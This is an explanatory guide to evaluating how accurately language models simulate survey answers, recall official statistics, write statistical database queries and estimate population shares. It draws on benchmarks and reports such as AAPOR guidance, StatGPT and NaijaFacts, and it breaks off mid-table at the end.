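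The correction works for RMSE too, but the checker has to subtract the squared errors and then take the square root. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 5 points against surveys with an effective sample of 400, whose typical error is 2.5 points near 50%. The model's real error is √(25 − 6.25), or 4.3 points, which makes it as accurate as a random sample of about 133 people, rather than the 100 implied by the uncorrected RMSE.

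Sampling noise also distorts the ratio of the model's between-group variance to the survey's. If the true standard deviation between countries is 6 points and sampling error has a standard deviation of 3, the survey's variance is 36 + 9 = 45. A perfect model would then have a ratio of 36/45 = 0.80 and would wrongly appear to understate the differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for this by splitting each society's respondents into two halves and counting only the variation that the halves share.

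Composite scores need a human reference as well. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) combines five tests, including tests of distributions and correlations, into one score. A held-out group of real respondents scored 0.825, so a language model scoring 0.80 would be close to the human level, though well short of 1. A statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.824, which suggests that a simple method can also reach the human level on this test. Libovický uses differences between countries as the yardstick. On a scale from 0 to 1, average answers typically differed by about 0.09 between the US and the UK and 0.26 between Germany and Iran.

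### Why the pass mark depends on the use

The even guess was closer than the model on the police question, but it can't show which answer is most common. The model put all three answers in the right order, so it is the better choice when only the order matters. Neither is accurate enough to use for the percentages.

Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), decline to set universal thresholds for this reason. They ask researchers to choose the measure and the pass mark for each task before using the model in earnest. The marks below are only examples:

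| Use | What to measure | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a questionnaire | Faults found | Finds most of the known faults in an old draft |
| Ranking options | Order of the options | Picks the survey's top option in 9 of 10 past questions with a clear winner |
| Reporting a percentage | RMSE and bias | RMSE below 3 points, and lower than repeating the last survey |
| Replacing a sample | Percentages, subgroups, spread and links between answers | Each close to the noise floor on recent questions about the same topic |

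Drafting a questionnaire needs the least accuracy. Simulated respondents can expose a question that sends people to the wrong follow-up, and the researchers can then check whether the fault is real. Ranking groups needs more care, especially when a company wants to know which one to target, because a low average error doesn't show that the ranking is right. Chen and colleagues found that models picked a different group from the human data in 50% to 72% of cases.

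For a published percentage, the checker can use an equivalence test. The model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference from the survey lies within a margin chosen in advance. An ordinary significance test is too easy to pass when the survey is small. An equivalence test with a narrow margin requires a large survey. For a result near 50%, confirming a 2-point margin takes about 1,700 people even if the model matches the survey exactly, and a 5-point margin takes about 270. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives an example that passes a 2-point test with 100 people and 123 simulated answers. Samples that small could not pass, because the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points with the variance the paper assumes.

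Rothschild and colleagues consider replacing a human sample with a model the riskiest use, and they recommend questioning at least some people as well. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that agreement with human data on past questions can justify using a model to explore ideas or choose which study to run, but can't rule out bias on a new question, so confirming a hypothesis requires human data and a statistical correction. They cite a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A validation that covered only effects that were significant in people would have missed the second result.

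These frameworks divide up the checks differently. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues check individual predictions, distributions and relationships separately, and refuse to combine them into one score because good results on one could hide failure on another. Chen and colleagues want individual and overall accuracy reported separately against simple baselines, along with the share of unusable answers. They also warn against assuming that a larger model is safer. Rothschild and colleagues add checks of whether the result holds when the prompt is reworded and when the test is repeated. If a checker tries ten prompts and reports only the best result, that result is partly luck, so the prompt should be final before the test begins.

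### What to record

A test result applies to one model, used in one way, at one time. Rothschild and colleagues list details that others need to repeat the work, and most apply to a small check as well:

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Full version name, and whether access was through an app or a programming interface |
| Date | Every day on which the model answered |
| Prompt | Exact text, including standing instructions and any earlier conversation the model could draw on |
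| Settings | Temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and anything else changed from the default |
| Runs | How many, and how the checker combined them |
| Search | On or off, and which pages the model opened |
| Refusals | How many answers were missing or unusable, and how the checker treated them |

Settings can matter more than the choice of model. Libovický had Mistral, a small open model, reason before answering and compared its answers with those of Americans. The mean squared difference was 0.022 when the software picked words at random according to their probabilities, and 0.188 when it always picked the most likely word. The smaller figure is similar to the difference between two Western countries, and the larger one is larger than the difference between the US and Iran.

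Dropping refusals before calculating percentages can hide how many answers are missing. If 44, 28 and 8 of 100 simulated respondents choose the three answers to the police question and 20 refuse, the percentages are still 55%, 35% and 10%, as before, even though a fifth of the answers are missing. When Chen and colleagues asked one small model for probabilities on the World Values Survey, 85% of its answers were unusable.

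The date matters because companies update models without notice. Rothschild and colleagues suggest periodically asking the model a fixed set of questions, so that researchers don't mistake a change in the model for a change in public opinion.

### What to disclose

The polling website 50+1 (2026) explained why it would not collect "synthetic polls". It described one release that looked like a poll but disclosed only in a note at the bottom that the company Aaru had questioned computer programs instead of people.

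AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended that June, now limits the terms "participant" and "respondent" to human beings and says researchers should not call AI-created data a "poll" or "survey". Anyone who includes such data in a study of public opinion has to identify it, describe how they generated it and give the number of human responses. They also have to state what the AI did and at what stage researchers checked its output, or say that this is unknown. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the checklist for its transparency program, contains the same requirements.

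In their sample wording for a release, Rothschild and colleagues state that synthetic responses can't produce a margin of error. They also advise against publishing the number of AI instances, which is a poor indicator of data quality. The number of runs still belongs in the technical record because it helps others repeat the test.

Market researchers have a separate international code from the International Chamber of Commerce and Esomar, an industry association. ICC/Esomar (2025) requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and how much human oversight there was, and to be open about known or suspected biases. When they publish findings, researchers and their clients must disclose whether AI or synthetic data played a significant role. Neither code specifically requires the model version, settings or number of runs behind simulated answers, so a release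 could comply with both and still leave out what another researcher would need to repeat the test.

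## Checking published figures that a model recalls or looks up

A figure that a model recalls or looks up is correct only if it matches the number the named source published, so the survey's margin of error doesn't affect the grade. The checker counts the correct answers instead of averaging how many points they are off.

### Asking and grading

The question should state the source, group, definition and period. If the diabetes question leaves out the period, 14.7% may be a fair answer for 2021, and the checker can't tell whether the model lacks the newer figure of 15.8% or has both and output the older one.

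Each attempt needs a new conversation, with any memory of past chats turned off. Within a conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it may repeat them, and ten identical answers may be no better evidence than one.

Several attempts are necessary because the same model can give different numbers to the same question. A model that is wrong 26% of the time would still get ten answers in a row right about 5% of the time (0.74 to the tenth power is 0.05), so ten right answers out of ten don't rule out an error rate that high. By the same reasoning, thirty out of thirty are still compatible with an error rate of about 10%. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, for example if it learned only the 14.7% figure.

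A simple grade of right or wrong doesn't distinguish an invented number from a real one that belongs to another year. Four grades do, as in these replies to the question about all adults with diabetes in 2021–2023:

| Answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | Correct | Matches the source |
| 14.7% | Correct for another year | The CDC's figure for adults in 2021 |
| 11.3% | Correct for another definition | Diagnosed cases only |
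| 13.1% | Wrong | Matches none of the listed figures |
| "I don't have a reliable figure" | Declined | No number given |

The checker should list the alternative figures before asking the model. Otherwise, a long enough search will find a year or definition that makes almost any answer look correct.

An evaluation should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a user can see a refusal but may not notice a plausible error. Suppose that, on the same 100 questions, one model gets 50 right and 50 wrong, while another gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Both have the same number of correct answers, but the first gives five times as many false figures.

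The tolerance should allow for rounding and little else. A good rule is to round the published figure to the number of decimals in the answer and require a match, so "16%" is correct for 15.8%. A looser tolerance can accept the wrong figures that the test is meant to catch. Accepting anything within 10% of 15.8% would pass every answer from 14.3% to 17.3%, including the 2021 figure and the age-adjusted one. If two candidate figures round to the same whole number, the question should ask for a decimal place.

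Software can apply this rule to a bare number. Answers in sentences are harder to grade, so researchers often have another language model do it. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as the judge and told it to accept numbers that were "the same or very close". They gave 89% for 88.9% as an example but set no limit on the difference. They also told it to accept a correct number without its unit, which is harmless for "1.41" children per woman but could hide a confusion between thousands and millions. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. The researchers left a comparison with human graders to future work.

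Lenient grading inflates measured accuracy most when a model is usually wrong. If a model gets 20% of answers right and the judge passes 5% of the wrong ones, its measured accuracy is 24%. It is safer to have the judge copy out the number, unit and year, let software compare them with the reference figure, and check a random sample of the grades by hand.

### How well models remember official statistics

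Afolabi and colleagues wanted to know why models fail on Nigerian statistics. A model that fails to give Nigeria's fertility rate when asked in Yorùbá may not have learned the figure, or may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it in Yorùbá. To distinguish these causes, they asked the same questions in several languages and about several countries.

Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and translated them into English. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the UK and the US, replacing it with a local equivalent where necessary. That made 1,500 questions for each of eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and two small models adapted to African languages. The average percentages of correct answers were:

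| Language of the question | US | UK | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In English, accuracy was 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the US. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points on Nigerian questions and by more than 20 on British and American ones, where accuracy in English was higher. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 answered 66% to 79% of the UK and US questions correctly in English, but only 28% or 29% of the Nigerian ones. The highest Nigerian score in any language was 31%, by GPT-5.6 in Igbo. That is three points above its English score, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions.

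Afolabi and colleagues also kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for the answers in English. Average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +1.9 points, depending on the language. So the models did not fail because they had trouble expressing the answer, and their low scores on English questions suggest that they mostly lacked the facts.

The 20% figure overstates how well models recall Nigerian numbers. Eleven questions were about the statistical system, such as what TFR (total fertility rate) stands for, and the models got 59.8% of those right. They got only 8.6% of the questions from the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey right.

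That survey supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions, and its final report came out in 2025, so some models may have finished training before it was published. The researchers reject this as an explanation for the wrong answers because the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census (9.2% correct), but there were only three such questions. Because so many questions draw on one report, the test also covers fewer than 100 independent facts.

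In a second, much broader test, Claude Opus 5 answered 6,689 English questions about all 54 African countries. Most of the statistics came directly from World Bank and survey databases. The model got 96% right on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. It again graded its own answers, this time with notes on which variants to accept. Self-grading could have raised or lowered these scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

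Earlier tests found parts of the same pattern. WorldBench (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested models on the same World Bank questions about different countries and found large differences in accuracy between regions. LocalBench (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested models on questions about US counties. Afolabi and colleagues report that its best results were 56.8% on narrative questions and under 15.5% on numerical ones. Models can therefore do poorly on numerical questions about small places, even in a country that dominates the web.

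Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the problem is the format of the data. The Nigerian figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. They haven't tested this by training a model on the tables. If they are right, giving a model access to the tables when it answers should help more than training it on more ordinary text.

### Asking a chatbot for economic statistics

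Economic growth in the G7, a group of seven large, rich economies, is among the most widely reported of all statistics. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tested whether ChatGPT could supply it. The blog Conversable Economist gives the prompt, which asked for a table of G7 growth rates for 2018 to 2025 from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The researchers entered it 25 times:

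| How they asked | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each time in a new conversation | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

These are probably percentages of the growth rates within the tables, because percentages of ten whole tables could only be multiples of 10%. Each table should have 56 growth rates, one for each country and year.

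The 17% is a better guide than the 34% to what a new user would get. The ten answers behind the 34% came from the same conversation and could have influenced one another. A good first table might have raised all of them, so the 34% doesn't show that asking again in the same conversation helps. The 14% also comes from a single conversation, so it is weak evidence that loading the report made the answers worse. But it does show that a model can have the right document in a conversation and still fail to copy the right numbers from it.

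The prompt doesn't specify which issue of the IMF's figures to use. The IMF revises past growth rates and publishes new forecasts in each issue, so the correct table depends on the month when someone asks. A model that reproduced the previous issue perfectly would get many of the numbers wrong. If the prompt named the issue, such as October 2025, the checker could grade answers that match an earlier issue separately.

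Neither the IMF's summary nor the blog gives the version of ChatGPT or the average size of its errors. An earlier IMF presentation, *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), has an example of how plausible such errors can look. A chatbot's figure for government debt is 117.1, while the October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* has 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The chatbot's figure is about 5% below gross debt and 20% above net debt, so a reader who didn't know which measure to expect would have no reason to doubt it.

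The UK's Market Research Society asked about older data. As the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes, its testers asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the UK's quarterly GDP change in 1973. They ran the test on June 4 and 5, 2025. Some of the answers were:

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
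| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first try | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second try | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Google search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |

ChatGPT declined to answer on a second attempt, and Perplexity gave different numbers every time. Claude found the right sources but gave no figures. The testers also ran Meta's Llama model without web access. Its four answers for the first quarter ranged from −1.5% to 0.5%, all far below 4.9%.

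Some of the wrong answers may have been published figures that the ONS later revised. The testers found two ONS pages with different numbers, apparently because the ONS had revised its figures for the first two quarters of 1973 at some point since 2018. ChatGPT got only those two quarters wrong, so it may have given figures from an older release.

The Google summary may have answered a different question, because "quarter by quarter" could mean the change from the previous quarter or from the same quarter a year earlier. Compounding the four ONS rates gives growth of 3.7% over the year to the fourth quarter, which matches one of Google's two figures for that quarter. Grading the answer "wrong" would hide this ambiguity, and a clearer question might have avoided it.

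This was one question about one country, and the companies have since replaced many of the models, so we can't use it to rank today's products. But it shows why a single correct answer is weak evidence, since anyone who tried Copilot only on the second occasion would have thought it reliable.

### Turning a question into a database query

A web search may return three different numbers from a news story, an old release and a current table, and the model has to choose among them. A database query avoids that choice by specifying one series. In the IMF's StatGPT, a language model writes the query and the number comes from the database.

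The Market Research Society describes how StatGPT works. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into a query in SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistics. The query identifies the dataset and uses codes to specify details such as the country, indicator and year. StatGPT sends the query to the organization that holds the data, which returns the matching values in a standard format. A language model then uses those values to write the answer.

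Translating a user's request into a query for a specific data series is the hard part. Tebrake gives the example of a user who wants "some economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7. At least twenty organizations publish such data, and inflation alone could mean a consumer price index, a price index for personal consumption or the price deflator for the whole economy. All three are legitimate measures, but their numbers differ. A system can ask the user which one they want or choose a default, but if it doesn't disclose the default, the user may never learn that there were other options.

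Ordinary chatbots can do something similar with the right tools. An independent developer's *imf-mcp-server* lets models such as Claude and Gemini query IMF data through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside data and software. The model first lists the available datasets, then gets the details of one and queries it. By default, the list leaves out past editions, such as the October 2025 *World Economic Outlook*. A model that doesn't change this setting may return today's revised figure to someone who asked for the one in an earlier edition.

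Google's Data Commons combines public statistics from many agencies in one database, with shared names for places and variables, so a model doesn't need each agency's codes. Google's tools for querying it include DataGemma, a pair of models released in 2024. One of them writes a Data Commons query beside each statistic it generates, so the software can show the retrieved value next to the model's own. Because the database mixes sources, the user still needs to check which agency a figure came from and how that agency defined it.

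Statistical agencies can also make their data easier for models to use. The World Bank's *DECDG AI for Data* page describes a program to structure and document the bank's data for AI systems, including through MCP. Users without such a tool can narrow the request themselves. Tebrake and colleagues recommend starting with a prompt about the general subject, then settling on a dataset, and only then asking for the figure.

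### How often the query is wrong

The IMF says in its summary that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figures "every time". Even an exact figure can be the wrong one, for example if the query specifies Austria instead of Australia. The Market Research Society thought the approach was sound in principle but had seen only demonstrations, and at the time StatGPT had no connection to the UK's national data services. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how well language models write database queries for other statistical offices.

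Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty tasks using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. A typical task was to find the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. The model had to write a program that fetched the data and calculated the answer. Every task named the right dataset, so the model didn't have to find it. Necula ran each task three times under each of four conditions:

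| What the model received | Fully correct | Wrong, among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Also a list of the dataset's codes and units | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Also up to three attempts, without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The list of codes helped most with choosing the data. Without it, 39 of the 90 answers used wrong filters, such as the wrong age group or indicator, and with it only four did.

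Extra attempts helped by fixing programs that visibly failed, for example by crashing or printing output in the wrong format. The model got another try only in those cases. Many of these failures had nothing to do with statistics. In the condition with codes but only one attempt, a safety check rejected 15 programs because they loaded a forbidden module. A second try usually fixed such problems, whether or not the model saw the error message. But the number of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer fell only from 23 to 21 with error messages and to 18 without. Most of these errors were in the units or structure of the answer. Units are easy to confuse because a change from 5% to 7% is an increase of two percentage points but also an increase of 40 percent.

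Part of the measured error came from the grading. In an earlier run, Necula hadn't specified how to label the entries in a ranking or write the units. The scoring software marked rankings with the right countries and values as wrong because the model had labelled the country "geo" where the software required "code". After Necula specified the format and reran the test, the score when the model was given three attempts and error messages rose from 53.3% to 76.7%. A grader can be too strict as well as too lenient, so it is worth reading some of the rejected answers before attributing the errors to the model.

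Users rarely know which dataset they need. Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) made finding it part of their test in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*. They collected 2,241 tables from Statistics Netherlands and tested four models on about 300 questions in English and 300 in Dutch. The models had to write a query in SQL, a common database language.

The better of two search methods returned all the tables needed to answer a question in its top five results for 65% of English questions and 56% of Dutch ones. For the remaining questions, a model that used those results could not have given a complete answer, however well it wrote the query. Many tables look almost the same. Some regional statistics have a separate table for each year because municipalities merge, and the descriptions of these tables differ only in the year.

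When the researchers supplied the right tables, GPT-6 Sol selected exactly the right data for 70% of questions and Llama 4 Maverick for 31%. The most common mistake was a missing or wrong code for a category such as a region, an industry or a type of school. Depending on the model, 18% to 23% of English queries and 27% to 35% of Dutch queries lacked a code they needed. In most of these cases, the model used a wrong code instead of leaving the category out.

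All four models chose wrong categories for 45 of 307 English questions and 79 of 294 Dutch ones. Asking a second model is a poor check on a lookup because the same unclear label can mislead both.

About a quarter of the queries that ran and selected exactly the right data still didn't return exactly the right numbers. For instance, a model might add figures that it should have averaged. Questions about proportions were hard even when the model had the right table, possibly because it had to choose both the right figure and the right total to divide it by.

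No model got more than 16% of answers right on a measure that ignores layout but requires every value in the output to match. This score understates the models' accuracy. Depending on the run, 17% to 53% of answers had the right data and values but failed, usually because their columns differed from the expected ones. For example, when asked how much electricity the culture, sports and recreation sector in Amstelveen had used in 2010, GPT-6 Sol returned only the value. Its answer failed because the expected output also had columns for the place, year and sector.

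Even when a query uses the right code, the figure it returns may not mean what the user expects. Lageweg and colleagues note that "green energy" includes biomass in one Dutch table and excludes it in another, and that in 2023 the statistical office changed how it calculates electricity prices in its consumer price index. A query spanning that change would run without an error but return a series that is not comparable over time.

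### Tracing a number to its table cell

The checker should be able to trace the number in the answer to one cell in a published table, or to the cells from which the model calculated it. A link to the agency's home page or the title of a report isn't enough. An example from Lageweg and colleagues shows what a full trace contains. The question was about the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004.

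| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Table | 03753eng, from Statistics Netherlands |
| Type of education | A025280, primary schools |
| Ideological basis | A041917, Roman Catholic |
| School size | A041906, less than 101 pupils |
| Periods | 2003SJ00 and 2004SJ00 |
| Calculation | Average of the two periods |
| Result | 13,755 |

With this record, anyone can fetch the two numbers again and repeat the calculation. Statistics Netherlands gives each table a fixed identifier that also appears in the address of its data service. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) gives the example of 85332ENG, a table of births in the Caribbean Netherlands. The checker should run the query outside the chatbot, because asking the model whether its number is right only produces another model answer. The record should also include the query's date and a saved copy of its result, in case the agency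 later revises the data.

The next step is to look up what each code means and compare it with the question. In the Dutch example, the codes are right, but the result is easy to misread. The figure of 13,755 pupils is the total for all small Roman Catholic primary schools, averaged over two periods. It can't be the average per school, because each of these schools has fewer than 101 pupils. Calculating that average would also require the number of schools.

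If the model took its figure from a PDF or a web page, the checker opens the document and finds the figure's row and column. The headings and footnotes usually give the unit, the population and any break in the series. For a percentage, it helps to find the number of people it is a percentage of, since that exposes errors such as confusing Pew's 42% of chatbot users with its 20% of all adults.

Software can do part of this checking automatically. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal (Solatorio, 2025), the model attaches a tag to each number it writes, pointing to a record of the retrieved value with its indicator, place, date and unit. Before the answer appears, a separate program compares the number with the record and marks it as verified if they match. A number that fails the comparison gets a warning, and one without a tag gets no mark. The model can't fake the mark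 by writing "verified", because the display software adds it.

The operator decides what counts as a match. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses and rounding to one decimal for economic growth. The World Bank's figure for growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.7%, so an answer of 6% passes if the operator allows rounding to whole numbers. But Solatorio's rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so 6.4% would also pass. Rounding only the published figure, to the precision of the answer, would still accept 6% but reject 6.4%.

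The mark shows that the model copied a number correctly from a record, which ChatGPT failed to do when it had access to the IMF's report. It doesn't show that the record fits the question. If a user asks for net debt and the system retrieves gross debt, the number will match its record and appear as verified. Someone still has to check that the record's indicator, place, date and unit match what the user wanted to know.

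## Checking a model's estimates of shares and averages

A model can give very different estimates of the same share in different formats, so the accuracy of an estimate depends partly on how the checker asks for it.

### Four ways to get an estimate

The simplest way to get a model's estimate of a share, such as the share of American 16-year-olds who have ever used marijuana, is to ask for the percentage. Plečko and colleagues asked this as a multiple-choice question with 22 answers, running from "0%" and "0%-5%" up to "95%-100%" and "100%". They chose the answer the model gave the highest probability and used the midpoint of its range. An answer of 20% to 25% becomes 22.5%, so rounding alone can cause an error of up to 2.5 points.

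If a question has several possible answers, the checker can also ask the model for a percentage for each. If the answer is a single figure, the checker can ask for that figure and an interval that the model is, say, 95% sure contains the true value.

A third way is to put the question as a survey would ("Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?"), label yes as A and no as B, and read the probability of each letter as the next token. In an illustration by Plečko and colleagues, A has a probability of 0.01 and B has 0.03. The other 0.96 belongs to other tokens, such as words that could begin a sentence. To get a percentage, they divide the probability of yes by the total for both letters:

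0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%

After this calculation, an estimate looks the same whether the two letters together had 4% of the probability or 99%, so it helps to record the total too.

Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, and many reveal only those of the few most likely tokens. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that an answer option may then have no reported probability. One remedy is to supply the opening words of the reply, so that the next token is likely to be an answer. Probabilities are harder to calculate for answers longer than one token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses the example of three-letter airport codes, where calculating a probability for each of 300 airports would take 300 to 900 runs of the model.

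The last way is to repeat the question and count the answers. This works with any product, but 100 repetitions still leave a margin of error of about 10 points for a share near 50%. The answers may also hardly vary. In a test about travel destinations, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* found that repeated requests for one destination kept producing the same few places, while a single request for a whole distribution produced 34 or 35. Such a count shows which answer the model gives most often, but little about how common the others are.

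A varied distribution can still be wrong, so the results from each format need to be checked against human data. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine tasks drawn from a personality questionnaire and economic games. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated the distribution directly than when the researchers counted the models' individual answers. On personality questions, Claude Opus 5's Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 0.73 steps with counted answers and 0.36 with a stated distribution. For first moves in the games, on a scale from 0 to 100, the distance fell from 26.7 to 8.9.

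Counting did slightly better when the model predicted each person's answer to one question from that person's answers to the other 49 (0.34 against 0.39), probably because the model couldn't use those answers when it stated a distribution. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, was also an exception, ranking second of all the models on counted distributions and last on stated ones.

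If the checker counts answers, Moon and colleagues recommend asking the model to answer without reasoning first. They found that reasoning narrowed the range of answers, apparently because it committed the model to a single justification.

### Removing order bias

Models may favor an answer because of its letter or its place in the list, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with questions from the American Community Survey. Suppose a model gives yes a probability of 40% when it is option A and 20% when it is option B. Averaging the two gives 30%, an estimate that doesn't depend on which answer came first. Plečko and colleagues averaged over every possible order for questions with up to five answers, which have at most 120 orders, and over 120 random orders for longer lists.

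Averaging over both orders of the options stops any answer from benefiting from its position, but it can't recover knowledge that the model didn't use. A model that always picks A would average 50%, just like a model that consistently estimates one half. The gap between the results for the two orders distinguishes these cases, so the checker should report it along with the average. Plečko and colleagues didn't reorder the 22 percentage ranges in their direct questions, so a preference for certain letters could have affected those results.

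### A benchmark built from ten US datasets

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2024 that humanity had found a general way to learn distributions. Plečko and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the distributions that describe Americans. They used seven surveys on work and income, health, medical spending, drug use, household finances and social attitudes, and three sets of federal statistics on degrees, occupations and arrests.

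Of the 169 tasks, 75 are about how one thing varies with a single trait, such as diabetes with age. The other 94 combine two to five traits, such as depression by age, education, sex, race and income. Few respondents share all five traits, so for these tasks the researchers fitted a statistical model to the survey and used its predictions as the reference figures. The reference figures for the narrowest groups are therefore also a model's estimates, though they are based on real respondents.

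The score depends on the average distance between the model's percentages and the reference figures, with larger groups counting for more. The zero point is the better of two crude guesses: splitting people evenly among the answers or, for yes-or-no questions, giving everyone the majority answer. The formula is:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / crude guess's distance)

Negative scores count as 0. For example, diabetes rates in the three age groups are 3.6%, 17.7% and 27.3%. If we treat the groups as equally large, guessing that nobody has diabetes is wrong by an average of 16.2 points. A model with an average error of 8.1 points would therefore score 50, and one with an error of 16.2 points or more would score 0. A model can also score 0 with a fairly small error when the simple guess is hard to beat. Most Americans have health insurance, so guessing that everyone has it is close to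 correct.

The best models had these average scores:

| How the researchers got the estimate | One trait | Two to five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 22 | 17 |
| Direct question about the probability | 41 | 33 |

These models showed some knowledge of the population, and about twice as much when asked directly. They did best on arrests, census data, degrees and occupations. Three of those four sources publish the detailed tables online, so leakage into the training data may have helped. Plečko and colleagues looked for memorization in two models by checking whether the models scored higher on questions where their answers were more certain, and found no pattern of this kind. That check is designed to detect memorized questions and answers, so a model that had learned from the published tables might still pass it.

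Developers also train models to avoid stereotypes, which could distort answers about sex or race. But most models scored only slightly lower on the 118 tasks that mention either one, so the training explains little of their poor performance.

The researchers tested two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with direct questions on 63 of the 94 harder tasks. Both beat the open models. But giving every subgroup the population's overall share scored 46, and if that score had counted as 0, all the models would have scored close to 0.

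Web search didn't raise the scores either. The researchers picked 11 tasks on which GPT-4.1 had scored 0 and gave it access to the web, and it scored 0 on all of them again. Eight of the tasks were about marijuana, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes. This is weak evidence against search, because scores can't go below 0, so the estimates could have improved a good deal and still been worse than the crude guess. There may also have been little to find, since few web pages give marijuana use by education, sex and race together.

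### Is the overall share a fair baseline?

The baseline that scored 46 used the overall share from the same data as the reference figures, so it already had the overall level. The language models had to estimate both that level and the differences between groups.

In the diabetes example, the baseline of giving all three age groups the overall figure of 15.8% has an average error of 8.5 points and scores 47. A model whose estimates are 9 points too high for every group scores only 44, even though it gets the differences between the groups exactly right. A model that scores below the baseline may therefore still estimate those differences accurately and have only the overall level wrong.

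Chen and colleagues fitted the baseline on one half of the respondents and tested it on the other, but this doesn't remove the baseline's advantage. In a large survey the two halves have nearly the same average, so the baseline still uses a figure that the model has to estimate. Even setting the zero point requires knowing which answer the majority gave.

Comparing a model with a baseline that repeats the overall figure is fair if users can look that figure up. Anyone can quickly find the national diabetes rate, for example, so a model that does worse than repeating it is no help. If nobody has published the overall figure, users can't apply the baseline, and the model shouldn't have to beat it.

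Testing the overall level and the differences between subgroups separately is more informative. For the level, the checker compares the model's estimate for the whole population with the last published figure. For the differences, the checker puts the true overall share in the prompt and asks only for the subgroups. The baseline then has no advantage, so a model that loses to it adds nothing about the groups.

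### How many real data points an estimate is worth

Renda and colleagues' OpenEstimate benchmark compares the accuracy of models' estimates with that of estimates from small samples of real data. It has 178 targets: 74 from the NHANES health survey, 43 on salaries from the jobs site Glassdoor, and 61 on company finances from PitchBook, a database of investments. Nineteen describe a whole dataset, such as the average weight of US adults. The rest describe subgroups defined by one to three randomly chosen conditions. The researchers dropped a subgroup if it had too few rows, or if its conditions moved the average by no more than its standard error.

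The model had to express its estimate as a probability distribution for the true average, and choose the distribution's type and parameters. For a share, it could use a beta distribution, whose mean is α/(α + β). With α = 16 and β = 84, the mean is 16% and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 9% to 24%. With α = 160 and β = 840, the mean is the same but the range shrinks to about 14% to 18%, so a model should use the larger numbers only if it has good reason to be that confident.

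This format also causes mistakes. For a lognormal distribution, a model must enter the natural logarithm of the median, so it should enter 3.4 for a median of 30 dollars. The prompt includes a warning that entering 30 would imply a median of about 10 trillion dollars. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made such serious unit errors that the researchers left it out of the accuracy comparison.

They compared the center of each distribution with an estimate from a few randomly drawn rows of the data, each for one person, job or company. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth on these percentages of targets:

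| Real data points | Health | Salaries | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
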